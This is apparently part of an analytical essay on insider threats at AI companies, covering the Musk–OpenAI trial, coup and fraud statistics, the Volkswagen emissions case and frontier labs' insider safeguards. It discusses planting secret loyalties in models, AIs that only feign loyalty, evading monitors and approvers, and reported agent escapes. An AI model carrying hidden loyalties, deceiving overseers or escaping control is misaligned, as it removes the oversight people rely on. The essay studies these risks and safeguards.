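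Musk's emails support a milder reading. He wrote that month that he would have control at first but that this would "change quickly". He wanted a board of 12 or perhaps 16 people, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence, and he thought that if all the other members opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose. *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for funding OpenAI in court* (Shah, 2026) reports that he told the court he had expected his stake to shrink as new shareholders joined, as it had at Tesla, where he now owns about 15%. Sutskever testified that Musk wanted control because he felt his other businesses had suffered when he gave some of it up, a reason many founders outside AI would also give.

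### What the trial added

Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk had at one point asked for 90% of OpenAI's shares. When the co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said he had not thought about it much but that control might pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk would not commit in writing to giving up long-term control, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). In Altman's experience, founders rarely gave up power when their companies were doing well.

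Altman told the jury that OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. As a defendant, he had an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2017 email supports him. In it, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Altman had stood his ground on the long-term control of AGI while they were ready to ignore the issue. Refusing Musk's terms was also expensive, because Musk had supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash donations, by his own account in Brockman's notes from that November. Refusing so large a donor is better evidence of sincerity than a statement in court, although OpenAI admits that its founders came close to accepting his terms. Still, opposing Musk's control does not show that Altman was willing to limit his own.

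Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive. Altman disclosed that in 2017 he was also considering a run for governor of California. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that former directors and executives described Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. When asked about his honesty, Altman mostly said he was unaware of the accusations or asked to see the testimony.

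The most relevant accusation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. If Murati is right, her account shows how a chief executive can get past a safeguard by claiming that somebody else has approved it. A wish to launch a product sooner could explain such a claim as well as any larger ambition.

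The court never decided whose account of the motives was correct. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Both sides also chose which passages to emphasise. OpenAI's summary of Musk's email about the board quotes his wish for initial control but leaves out his promise that this would change quickly, although the full email appears underneath. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting, during a call, that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the notes of the call, in which he was discussing how to turn the non-profit into some kind of corporation. Even Brockman's private journal can be read in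 more than one way. In one entry he wrote that he and his colleagues wanted Musk out, but also that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from him.

### Reasons an executive might give himself

Ambition is the simplest motive, and executives have plenty of lawful ways to pursue it. They can ask for shares with extra votes, merge companies, buy a rival or run for office. Musk's proposals for OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 included a controlling stake and a merger with Tesla. OpenAI's chairman testified that a consortium led by xAI made a formal takeover offer in February 2025, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). All of this happened in the open, and OpenAI could refuse. An executive's desire for control is therefore poor evidence that he would break the law to get more.

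The fictional chief executive in Kastner's scenario acts partly because he expects the government to push him aside. The founders' emails offer little support for this motive. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI that ended in a "government project", without giving a date, and he did not seem alarmed by this. Musk's lawyer told the jury that Musk had worried about the government doing too little. But OpenAI was a small laboratory then, and an executive with a far more valuable company to lose might feel differently.

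The documents give much more support to a third motive, the belief that one is the safest person to be in charge. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The next year, in an email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. By 2017 Musk's co-founders had the same fear about him. At the trial, Musk said that having an untrustworthy person in charge of AI would be a very big danger to the whole world, and he wanted the court to remove Altman.

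In each case, fear that somebody else would control AI became a reason to build it first or to decide who should run the company. These fears may all have been sincere, which is why this motive is worrying. An executive who believed that a worse person was about to win could see making the AI secretly loyal to him as a precaution, and would not have to think of himself as a dictator until much later, if ever.

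### Why employees turn on their employers

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which compares human insiders with AI systems that might betray their operators, Martin and Mercer (2025) report that most known human insiders turned against their organisations after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If AI companies are similar, background checks on new researchers will miss most future plotters, and a founder's early emails are weak evidence of what he will want ten years later. Martin and Mercer also caution that the evidence behind much of personnel security is limited.

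Investigators commonly sort insiders' motives into money, grievance, ideology and coercion. Money seems a weak reason for well-paid AI researchers to attempt anything as dangerous as a coup, but it can still tempt them into smaller betrayals, such as selling secrets. A foreign government could also offer them a laboratory or a high position as well as cash. Prosecutors in the OpenAI bugging case have left open whether the accused engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, hoped to help his own business prospects.

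Money may do more to keep employees quiet. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their shares would be good enough, and that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. A chief executive's plot needs many employees who do not ask questions, and valuable shares give them a reason not to. A faction of researchers could not count on this silence, because colleagues who own shares would want to stop anyone who endangered the company.

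Grievances are probably common. Altman testified that Musk had asked for a ranked list of OpenAI's researchers and their accomplishments so that the company could "take a chainsaw through" it, and that this badly damaged morale. But an angry researcher can get revenge faster by leaking a document or deleting an experiment than through a secret loyalty, which might not help anyone for years. He can also leave, since rival companies compete for experienced staff. A grievance seems more likely to make someone willing to join a conspiracy than to make him start one.

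Coercion is a more plausible motive than engineers' salaries suggest, because a high income does not protect an engineer whose parents live under a government that can arrest them. Martin and Mercer think insiders could do the most harm when a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. A state could recruit several employees without telling any of them about the others. This would remove one of a faction's main weaknesses, its members' need to trust one another. But the state would control the model, and the engineers might gain nothing except their families' safety.

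### Factions with a cause

Ideology is the motive that best fits an independent faction. Some people join AI companies because they think the technology will decide humanity's future, and they may accept risks they wouldn't take for a salary. They disagree sharply about what the danger is, so a faction could form on either side of that disagreement.

One kind of faction would think the company reckless. Its members might want a model that secretly slowed its own development, or one that would obey them in an emergency. They might describe the plan as protection against a coup by the chief executive. Their beliefs would also hold them back, since they fear powerful models with hidden goals. They could instead act openly by warning the board, speaking publicly or resigning. If a company punished people for doing so, a covert plan could look more reasonable to the few who were already tempted.

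The opposite kind of faction would think the company too timid. Its members might believe that safety rules were letting a rival company or China take the lead, or that elected governments were too slow to manage advanced AI. They would probably worry less about whether a loyal model could turn on them. But they could join a less cautious company or start their own, which many investors would gladly fund, so secrecy would appeal mainly to those who thought only their current employer could win.

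There is no public evidence that either kind of faction has existed. People who share an ideology can agree on an aim more easily than on a ruler. Ten researchers might agree that the model should protect humanity but disagree about who should decide how it does that.

### What each stands to gain and lose

A chief executive already has much of what a plotter might want. The trial revealed that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to Japan Today's *Musk 'wanted 90%' of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*. Someone in that position would risk his fortune, reputation and freedom for power he might not enjoy. A researcher usually has less to lose but would also gain less, because he would have to share power with the rest of the faction.

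Sharing power is harder than sharing money. After a successful coup, whoever controlled the model's next round of training could make it loyal to himself alone, and every member of the faction would know this beforehand. OpenAI's founders could not agree on how to share control of one company, even though they could have signed an enforceable contract. No court would enforce a faction's agreement. The members might have a model built that required all of them to approve major orders, but they would have to trust whoever built it.

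A rough calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let ruling be worth 1 and losing everything 0, and let *w* be the value of the future a person expects if he does nothing. Acting looks worthwhile to him only if *s* × *a* × *t* is greater than *w*, where *s* is the chance that the plot succeeds, *a* is the chance that the AI is truly loyal and *t* is the chance that his partners keep their word. All numbers in the table are invented.

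| Person | Doing nothing (*w*) | Success (*s*) | Loyal AI (*a*) | Faithful partners (*t*) | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented executive, alone | 0.8 | 50% | 70% | Not needed | 0.35 |
| Executive who expects to lose the company, alone | 0.3 | 50% | 70% | Not needed | 0.35 |
| Contented researcher in a faction | 0.5 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.105 |
| Researcher in a faction who expects a catastrophe | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.105 |

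The contented executive and the contented researcher both do better by doing nothing. The executive who expects to lose his company has a reason to act, which suggests that a forced merger, a dismissal or a government takeover could be dangerous. The researcher who expects a catastrophe has only a very slight reason to act, and he probably doubts that anyone can reliably control an AI's goals. If he put the chance of a loyal AI at 30%, the value of acting would fall to 0.045 and he would have no reason to try.

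The calculation leaves out conscience. Most people would refuse to overthrow a government however good their chances of success, and nothing in the emails or the testimony shows that OpenAI's founders are exceptions.

### An AI that only seems loyal

The chance that the AI is truly loyal is the hardest of these numbers for a plotter to estimate. The AI Futures Project points out that a chief executive who seizes power with a loyal AI looks the same from the outside as one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him. He cannot inspect the AI's goals directly, and either kind of AI would follow his orders, praise his judgement and help him get rid of his rivals. He would learn which kind he had only after he could no longer stop it.

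This uncertainty would deter a contented executive most. If there were a 70% chance that the AI was loyal, a plot that was otherwise certain to succeed would be worth 0.7 to him, less than the 0.8 he already has. The uncertainty would do little to deter someone who thought he, or the world, was about to lose everything anyway.

Technical staff have more reason than most executives to take the danger seriously. They know how often an audit misses a planted behaviour, and some have watched a model learn something other than what its trainers intended. A chief executive without technical skills would have to take someone else's word. In Kastner's story, he relies on copies of the AI assistant that did the tampering, and they would reassure him just as much if the assistant had goals of its own.

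An executive would also find it awkward to check the model's loyalty. The company's alignment team could test the model for him, but better tests would be more likely to show the team whom the model served. Researchers who built the loyalty themselves could test it privately, although without their colleagues' help and with much less computing power. They would therefore understand the risk better and could do more to reduce it, so it is unclear whether they would be more deterred than an executive. Nobody appears to have asked AI staff or executives how much this uncertainty would matter to them.

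Expertise can also make people overconfident. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Researchers were still working on it years later. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Both men were writing to a major donor and may have sounded surer than they felt. A researcher who really was that confident in his own methods would see little reason to fear that his model might act against him.

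## What coups and corporate fraud suggest about rank

There have been too few known plots at AI companies to show how an insider's rank affects his chances, but armies and ordinary businesses offer many more cases. Political scientists have catalogued nearly 500 military coup attempts since 1950, and fraud examiners regularly describe thousands of people who cheated their employers. People below the top make most of the attempts in both settings, but coups led from the top succeed more often, and frauds committed at the top each do more damage.

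### Generals, colonels and captains

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He sorts the attempts by the plotters' rank. Generals usually lead attempts from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle. Ordinary soldiers, sergeants and junior officers up to captain mount those from the bottom.

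*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that of the 471 coup attempts in Singh's data, 238 succeeded and 197 came from the middle or bottom ranks. Singh concludes that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank.

Albrecht and his co-authors compiled their own list of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, and divided the plotters by political position instead of rank. Elite officers already had a share of political power, for instance as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a junta, while combat officers had none. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their 191 attempts and combat officers in 29% of their 286, which works out at about 146 successful coups by elite officers and 83 by combat officers.

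Combat officers therefore led more coup attempts, but elite officers led more of the successful ones. Any one elite officer was also far more likely to lead an attempt than any one combat officer, because armies have so few elite officers. If there were 100 combat officers for every elite officer (an invented ratio), each elite officer would have been about 67 times as likely to lead an attempt.

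A person can become a political insider without rising in rank. In 1952 Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led a coup in Egypt as a political outsider, although a general, Naguib, took part. By 1954 Nasser sat on the ruling junta, so Albrecht and colleagues count his move against Naguib as an elite coup, even though he was still a colonel. A technical lead at an AI company could also become an insider without a promotion if the chief executive let her into the small group that controls the best models.

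### Making success look inevitable

Singh explains the commanders' advantage by describing a coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own countrymen, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. A plotter who seizes the main radio station therefore gains more by announcing that he has already won and that the important commanders support him than by defending his cause. The announcement may become true once enough people believe it.

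A general has better ways than a captain to create this belief. On AXRP, Davidson described a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotter calls a meeting of the top commanders and announces that everyone present has agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as support. A captain could not call that meeting. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several leaders and occupied much of the city centre, but Orbach writes that they became almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer.

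Seniority was not enough for the Soviet officials who tried to take power in 1991. They had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's supporters convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

Orbach accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh generalises too far. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his sample leaves out every coup before 1950. Orbach also gives more weight to ideology and civilians. The Japanese rebels of 1936 lost their remaining support once the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

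A reviewer in *Australian Outlook* suggests a simpler explanation for Singh's results, that higher-ranking officers may just have more troops and weapons. Capozza offers some evidence against this in *When Coups Win*, where he finds that the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates.

His main argument raises a different problem, which is that plotters choose when to move, so the success rate reflects the risk they will accept. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. Capozza says that the success rate has stayed near one half even as attempts have become rarer.

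Patience may therefore explain part of the gap between ranks. A comfortable general can wait for good odds, while a captain who expects to be arrested next week may act on poor ones. A contented chief executive would probably wait too. The 76.4% figure covers elite officers who thought the moment was right, so it does not give the odds for just any general, let alone for the head of a company.

### Leaders who already hold office

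In a self-coup, a sitting leader acts illegally against other parts of the government to gain more power or stay in office longer. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, in an article that Asia Times republished, count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

These numbers depend on what counts. Chin and Wright leave out Evo Morales's 2017 extension of his time in office in Bolivia because the courts approved it, but they include Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 American election. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024), which includes unelected leaders, counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and finds large discrepancies between existing datasets. Still, definitions would have to change a great deal to close the gap between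 four in five and one in two.

A sitting leader can present an illegal order as a normal one to officials who are used to obeying him. But he still needs them to obey, and most failed self-coups fail because military or party leaders defect. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he sent elite military units to occupy key institutions, according to GIGA (2025), but apparently had not secured the support of his own party's leaders. All 190 members of parliament present, including 18 from his party, voted against martial law, and it ended within hours.

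*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a draft study, finds that leaders who kept power through a self-coup generally ruled for longer than leaders who first came to power through a coup. So someone already in office may do harm for longer after seizing power, as well as being more likely to succeed.

A chief executive who pushed aside his AI company's board would be carrying out something like a self-coup, and would depend on his staff as a president depends on his officials. OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive in November 2023. A researcher faction would be more like combat officers, who are more numerous but have less authority.

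The comparison works less well for taking over a state. A chief executive has no troops and holds no public office. Albrecht and colleagues excluded coups led by people outside the military, so none of their elite officers was in a chief executive's position. The self-coup figures are much more applicable to a president who uses a company's AI than to anyone who works at the company.

### When soldiers no longer need persuading

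Singh's theory depends on soldiers changing sides because they think other soldiers are about to. A military robot with a secret loyalty would act for its principal whether or not he was impressive or others seemed likely to join in. That would remove the main handicap of low rank, so an unknown researcher could in principle win without making a speech, calling a meeting or giving his name.

Davidson suggested on AXRP that a plotter could succeed with 10% of the military's AI systems if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Past coups have also succeeded with a minority of the army, but the plotters had to convince the rest that resistance was hopeless.

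In a fully automated army, then, the coup figures would exaggerate how much rank matters, although a chief executive would keep his advantages in access and deployment. The figures would be a better guide while people still command most units and run most ministries. An engineer who announced that he controlled the army's drones would have trouble convincing a general to stand aside. The general would be more likely to believe the head of the company that made the drones, and might already know him.

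### Fraud by rank

Fraud is closer to the daily life of a company than a coup is. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people had cheated the organisation they worked for.

| Culprit's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | Not punished by the organisation |
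|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Owners and executives were responsible for about one case in six, but the median loss they caused was more than nine times that caused by employees. They stole for almost three times as long as employees did, and more than three times as fast. The previous edition had similar results. ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* reports that owners and executives accounted for 19% of cases in 2024, with a median loss of $500,000.

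Multiplying the number of cases at each rank by the average loss gives a rough estimate of the total damage. By this estimate, owners and executives caused about 44% of it, managers 32% and employees 24%. Managers and employees together did more damage than owners and executives because they accounted for five times as many cases. ACFE capped the most extreme losses before calculating the averages, so the executives' true share may be different.

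The sample is not random. ACFE asked each examiner to describe their largest case investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which leaves out many small thefts and probably understates the employees' share. The sample also includes only cases with an identified culprit, so it omits executives and employees who were never caught. The executive category groups the owner of a small shop with the finance director of a multinational. A founder who controls his AI company's shares may resemble the owner more than the director, since nobody can easily dismiss him.

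Examiners named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of fraud cases at every rank, which counts somewhat against the view that executives are dangerous mainly because they can override controls. Executives differed from lower ranks in "poor tone at the top", which examiners also blamed in about a fifth of executives' cases. An executive who sets lax rules has less need to override controls.

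### Accomplices and tips

Nearly half of the frauds involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 with one culprit, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE thinks this is partly because people who work together can get around controls that would stop each of them alone. In an AI company, the engineer who changes a training run and the colleague who reviews the change could do the same.

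The median fraud lasted 12 months however many people took part. If each extra accomplice adds a chance of exposure, as in the simple secrecy model, larger groups should have been caught sooner. Perhaps people recruit only accomplices they trust, or perhaps the extra risk of a leak roughly cancels out the benefit of disabling a control. The pattern may also arise because the data include only frauds that came to light. These figures don't support the idea that a faction would quickly give itself away just because it had several members.

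However, fraudsters can keep their agreement more easily than a faction could. They can divide the money as they go, and a partner who has already taken his share has a reason to stay silent. Members of a faction would get nothing until it had seized power, and they would be hiding a much more serious crime.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so about a quarter of all the frauds came to light through employees' tips. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would lose many of these informants, but it could benefit from automated checks. Frauds caught by automated monitoring of transactions and data had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips.

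Customers and vendors notice fraud because something is missing, such as a payment or a delivery. A secret loyalty might cause no such loss until its principal needed it. Some of the usual warning signs of fraud would also be absent. Examiners most often saw culprits living beyond their means (39%) or in financial difficulty (29%), and neither has much to do with wanting to control a government.

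The timescales are still informative. The plot in Kastner's scenario takes about 16 months, less than the 23 months that a typical executive fraud lasted. A faction might need several years, and only 5% of the frauds lasted longer than five years. But most fraudsters have to keep stealing and risk getting caught each time, while a faction might tamper only once and do nothing suspicious afterward.

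Fraud differs most from a seizure of power in what happens after discovery. Defrauded organisations recovered at least part of their losses in 44% of cases, and they could turn to the police and courts for help. Someone who had taken over a country could dismiss the police and the judges. The chance of success also matters much more than it does in fraud, because small thefts can add up to a large loss, while even a hundred failed attempts to seize power, however alarming, would not add up to one that succeeded.

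### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised when a laboratory was testing them and ran the pollution controls properly only then. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Anyone who planted a secret loyalty in an AI model would face a similar task, because the model would have to behave well whenever somebody examined it.

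In its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, Volkswagen admitted that the scheme began in 2006, after engineers and their supervisors realised they could not build a diesel engine that met strict new American emissions limits and appealed to enough buyers. Some engineers objected to the software, but a more senior manager told them to carry on and not to get caught. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide and kept it secret until 2015.

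Outsiders found the problem almost by accident. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected good results when it hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads. The engineers put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, while the BMW generally stayed within the limit.

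California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that did not solve the problem. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his managers and told Californian officials about the software. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September, when it still needed the regulators' approval to sell its next diesel models. According to Euronews (2025), the company has since paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation.

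American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who misled regulators, received seven years.

In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. It sentenced Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, to two years and seven months (Claims Journal, 2025). A department head for emissions control received a suspended sentence of 22 months. The most senior of the four, who had run development for the core Volkswagen brand, received the lightest sentence, 15 months suspended, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal*. All four could appeal.

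Courts have reached fewer conclusions about top executives. Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, confessed in 2023 to letting sales of the cars continue after the scandal broke, and received a suspended sentence and a fine. Martin Winterkorn, who ran the Volkswagen group until 2015, denies wrongdoing. The Braunschweig court separated his case from that of the four managers and had not decided whether he was guilty when it convicted them. Proceedings against 31 other defendants were also still open.

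The executives may have protected themselves better, or they may have known less, because the people below them had good reason to hide an embarrassing failure. On the evidence the courts have accepted so far, engineers and their direct managers were mainly responsible for the scheme. Hadler's role was close to that of a technical lead. The case is therefore good evidence that people well below the chief executive can hide for years what a company's main product does.

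The people behind Volkswagen's deception had an advantage that a researcher faction would lack, because the deception helped their employer. Colleagues who suspected something could tell themselves that they were protecting sales, their jobs and a project that management wanted. If 30 people knew, the secret would have had an even chance of lasting nine years if each person had about a 0.26% chance of reporting it in any given year. People in most companies probably report more often than that, since Volkswagen is famous partly because its secret lasted so long. Still, a chief executive who disguised a secret loyalty as a commercial feature might benefit from the same silence. A faction working against the company could not expect it, and neither could a chief executive whose staff realised that he was planning a coup.

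The engineers from West Virginia did not need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could buy or rent the cars and measure their exhaust on an ordinary drive with an instrument in the boot. Outsiders can test a publicly sold AI model in roughly the same way, by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. But no instrument measures loyalty, and a model might go for years without facing a situation where its loyalty mattered. If the chief executive kept the model to himself, outsiders could not test it at all.

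## Which safeguards bind which insider

Volkswagen faced regulators and, eventually, engineers who could test its cars without permission. An insider at an AI company would mainly have to get past rules that the company wrote for itself. Most of those rules seem designed to stop a junior employee who misuses access or an outsider who steals it, and few mention the chief executive.

### Whom the companies had in mind

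OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers insider threats in one row of a table. The company screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for anomalous activity, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. The row makes no exception for executives, but monitoring would flag a researcher who opened another team's files much more readily than a chief executive who did the same, because a chief executive's job has few fixed limits.

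The entry may be brief because OpenAI (2026) published the framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company's main safety document is still its *Preparedness Framework*. It was rewriting that document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

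Anthropic has been more explicit about insiders, but has not always strengthened its protections against them. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more capable models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). A skilled faction or a technical lead could well fall outside the narrower standard.

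The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 recommends a much stricter standard. It says that once AI can automate research, developers should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop employees from getting around it, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic also mentions the most privileged technical employees, who would include technical leads. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

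The recommendation would apply once AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once it had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to the second condition. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Still, the company may be near the point where its own recommendation for controls on its chief executive would apply.

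Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* ties the protection of model weights to security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. The third of RAND's five levels is the first that should stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. These protections are mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights, and a chief executive has little need to steal them.

### What a chief executive could waive

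Access limits are the most basic control. Anthropic published plans in October 2024 that described several levels of clearance, separate permissions for each role, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. A faction would have to collect permissions from several teams, and someone might question each request. OpenAI has apparently been looser. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, citing Reuters, says staff could access some research documents through Slack and GitHub as well as the shared code repository.

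A chief executive can ask for clearance or change who grants it. How easily he can do either depends on who runs security. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. At a company organised like this, a chief executive who wanted an exemption would have to ask someone for it, so one more person would know about it than if he ran security himself.

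Multi-party authorisation requires two or more independent people to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic planned to grant only temporary access to its model weights, and only after a written justification, a prompt on a hardware device and an employee's approval. Multi-party authorisation works well against one researcher but less well against a faction whose members can approve one another's requests, unless the company picks the approvers from a different team.

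A chief executive has a simpler way around the rule, because the approvers work for him. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each approver has a 50% chance of refusing an improper request from a colleague but only a 10% chance of refusing one from the chief executive. With two approvers, the colleague gets approval 25% of the time and the chief executive 81%. With five, the figures are about 3% and 59%. This suggests that adding approvers does much less to stop someone who can promote or dismiss them. An approver who answered to the board or worked for another organisation would make more difference than three extra employees.

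Logs make it harder to hide what happened, though they do not stop anybody by themselves. Anthropic plans what its policy calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central records of all critical AI development. AI would search these records for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, and for training data that conflicts with the company's published account of how its models should behave. A chief executive would find it harder to exempt himself, as Kastner's does, if the system recorded every exemption and somebody outside his control could read the list.

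Forethought suggests a related safeguard, a digital fingerprint of each model. The company would calculate a short code from the weights as soon as training ended and store it in several safe places. If anyone later altered the weights, the code would no longer match. Neither a faction nor a chief executive could then quietly swap in a different model, as long as at least one copy of the code was beyond their reach. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty planted during training, because the code would be calculated from weights that had already been tampered with.

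Monitoring of AI use inside companies improved a great deal in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

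OpenAI has also built a central control system called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research job has its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. Staff or an automated monitor can stop a job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until the system is working again. The company also checks constantly for models running outside the system.

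A faction would have real trouble carrying out a secret training run, because its members would have to register the job and, if the model acted as an agent, get a written safety argument approved. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that such documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it was still working out the details. A chief executive could have a private project approved as confidential, so it would appear to the monitors as a permitted job. The monitors were built mainly to catch models that disobey people, so they would be less likely to flag an AI that faithfully carried out a bad order.

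Safeguards also help only when they are switched on. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that companies had often not deployed their safeguards on models used internally. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. Nobody was plotting anything in those cases, but if a company often switches off its safeguards for testing, an insider of any rank can use testing as an excuse to ask for them to be switched off.

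The two companies also differ in how easily executives could change the written rules. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. At OpenAI, executives are among those who can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department manages the process. The company presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight," which is a weaker check than approval, and publishes them within 30 days. A chief executive may need only a single exemption for one person, however, and neither board would normally hear about that.

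### How tighter security can help the chief executive

A company worried about thieves and factions will usually reduce the number of people who can use its best model. That leaves fewer people who might misuse the model, but also fewer who might notice the chief executive misusing it. In the extreme case, the security team's restrictions give him exclusive access.

Limiting access to the best model could backfire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 researchers can use it. Each has a 0.01% chance of trying to seize power with it, and a 2% chance of noticing and stopping an attempt by the chief executive. The chance that at least one researcher tries is about 2%, and the chance that none would stop the chief executive is also about 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). If the company limits access to five researchers, the chance that one of them tries falls to 0.05%, but the chance that none would stop the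 chief executive rises to 90%.

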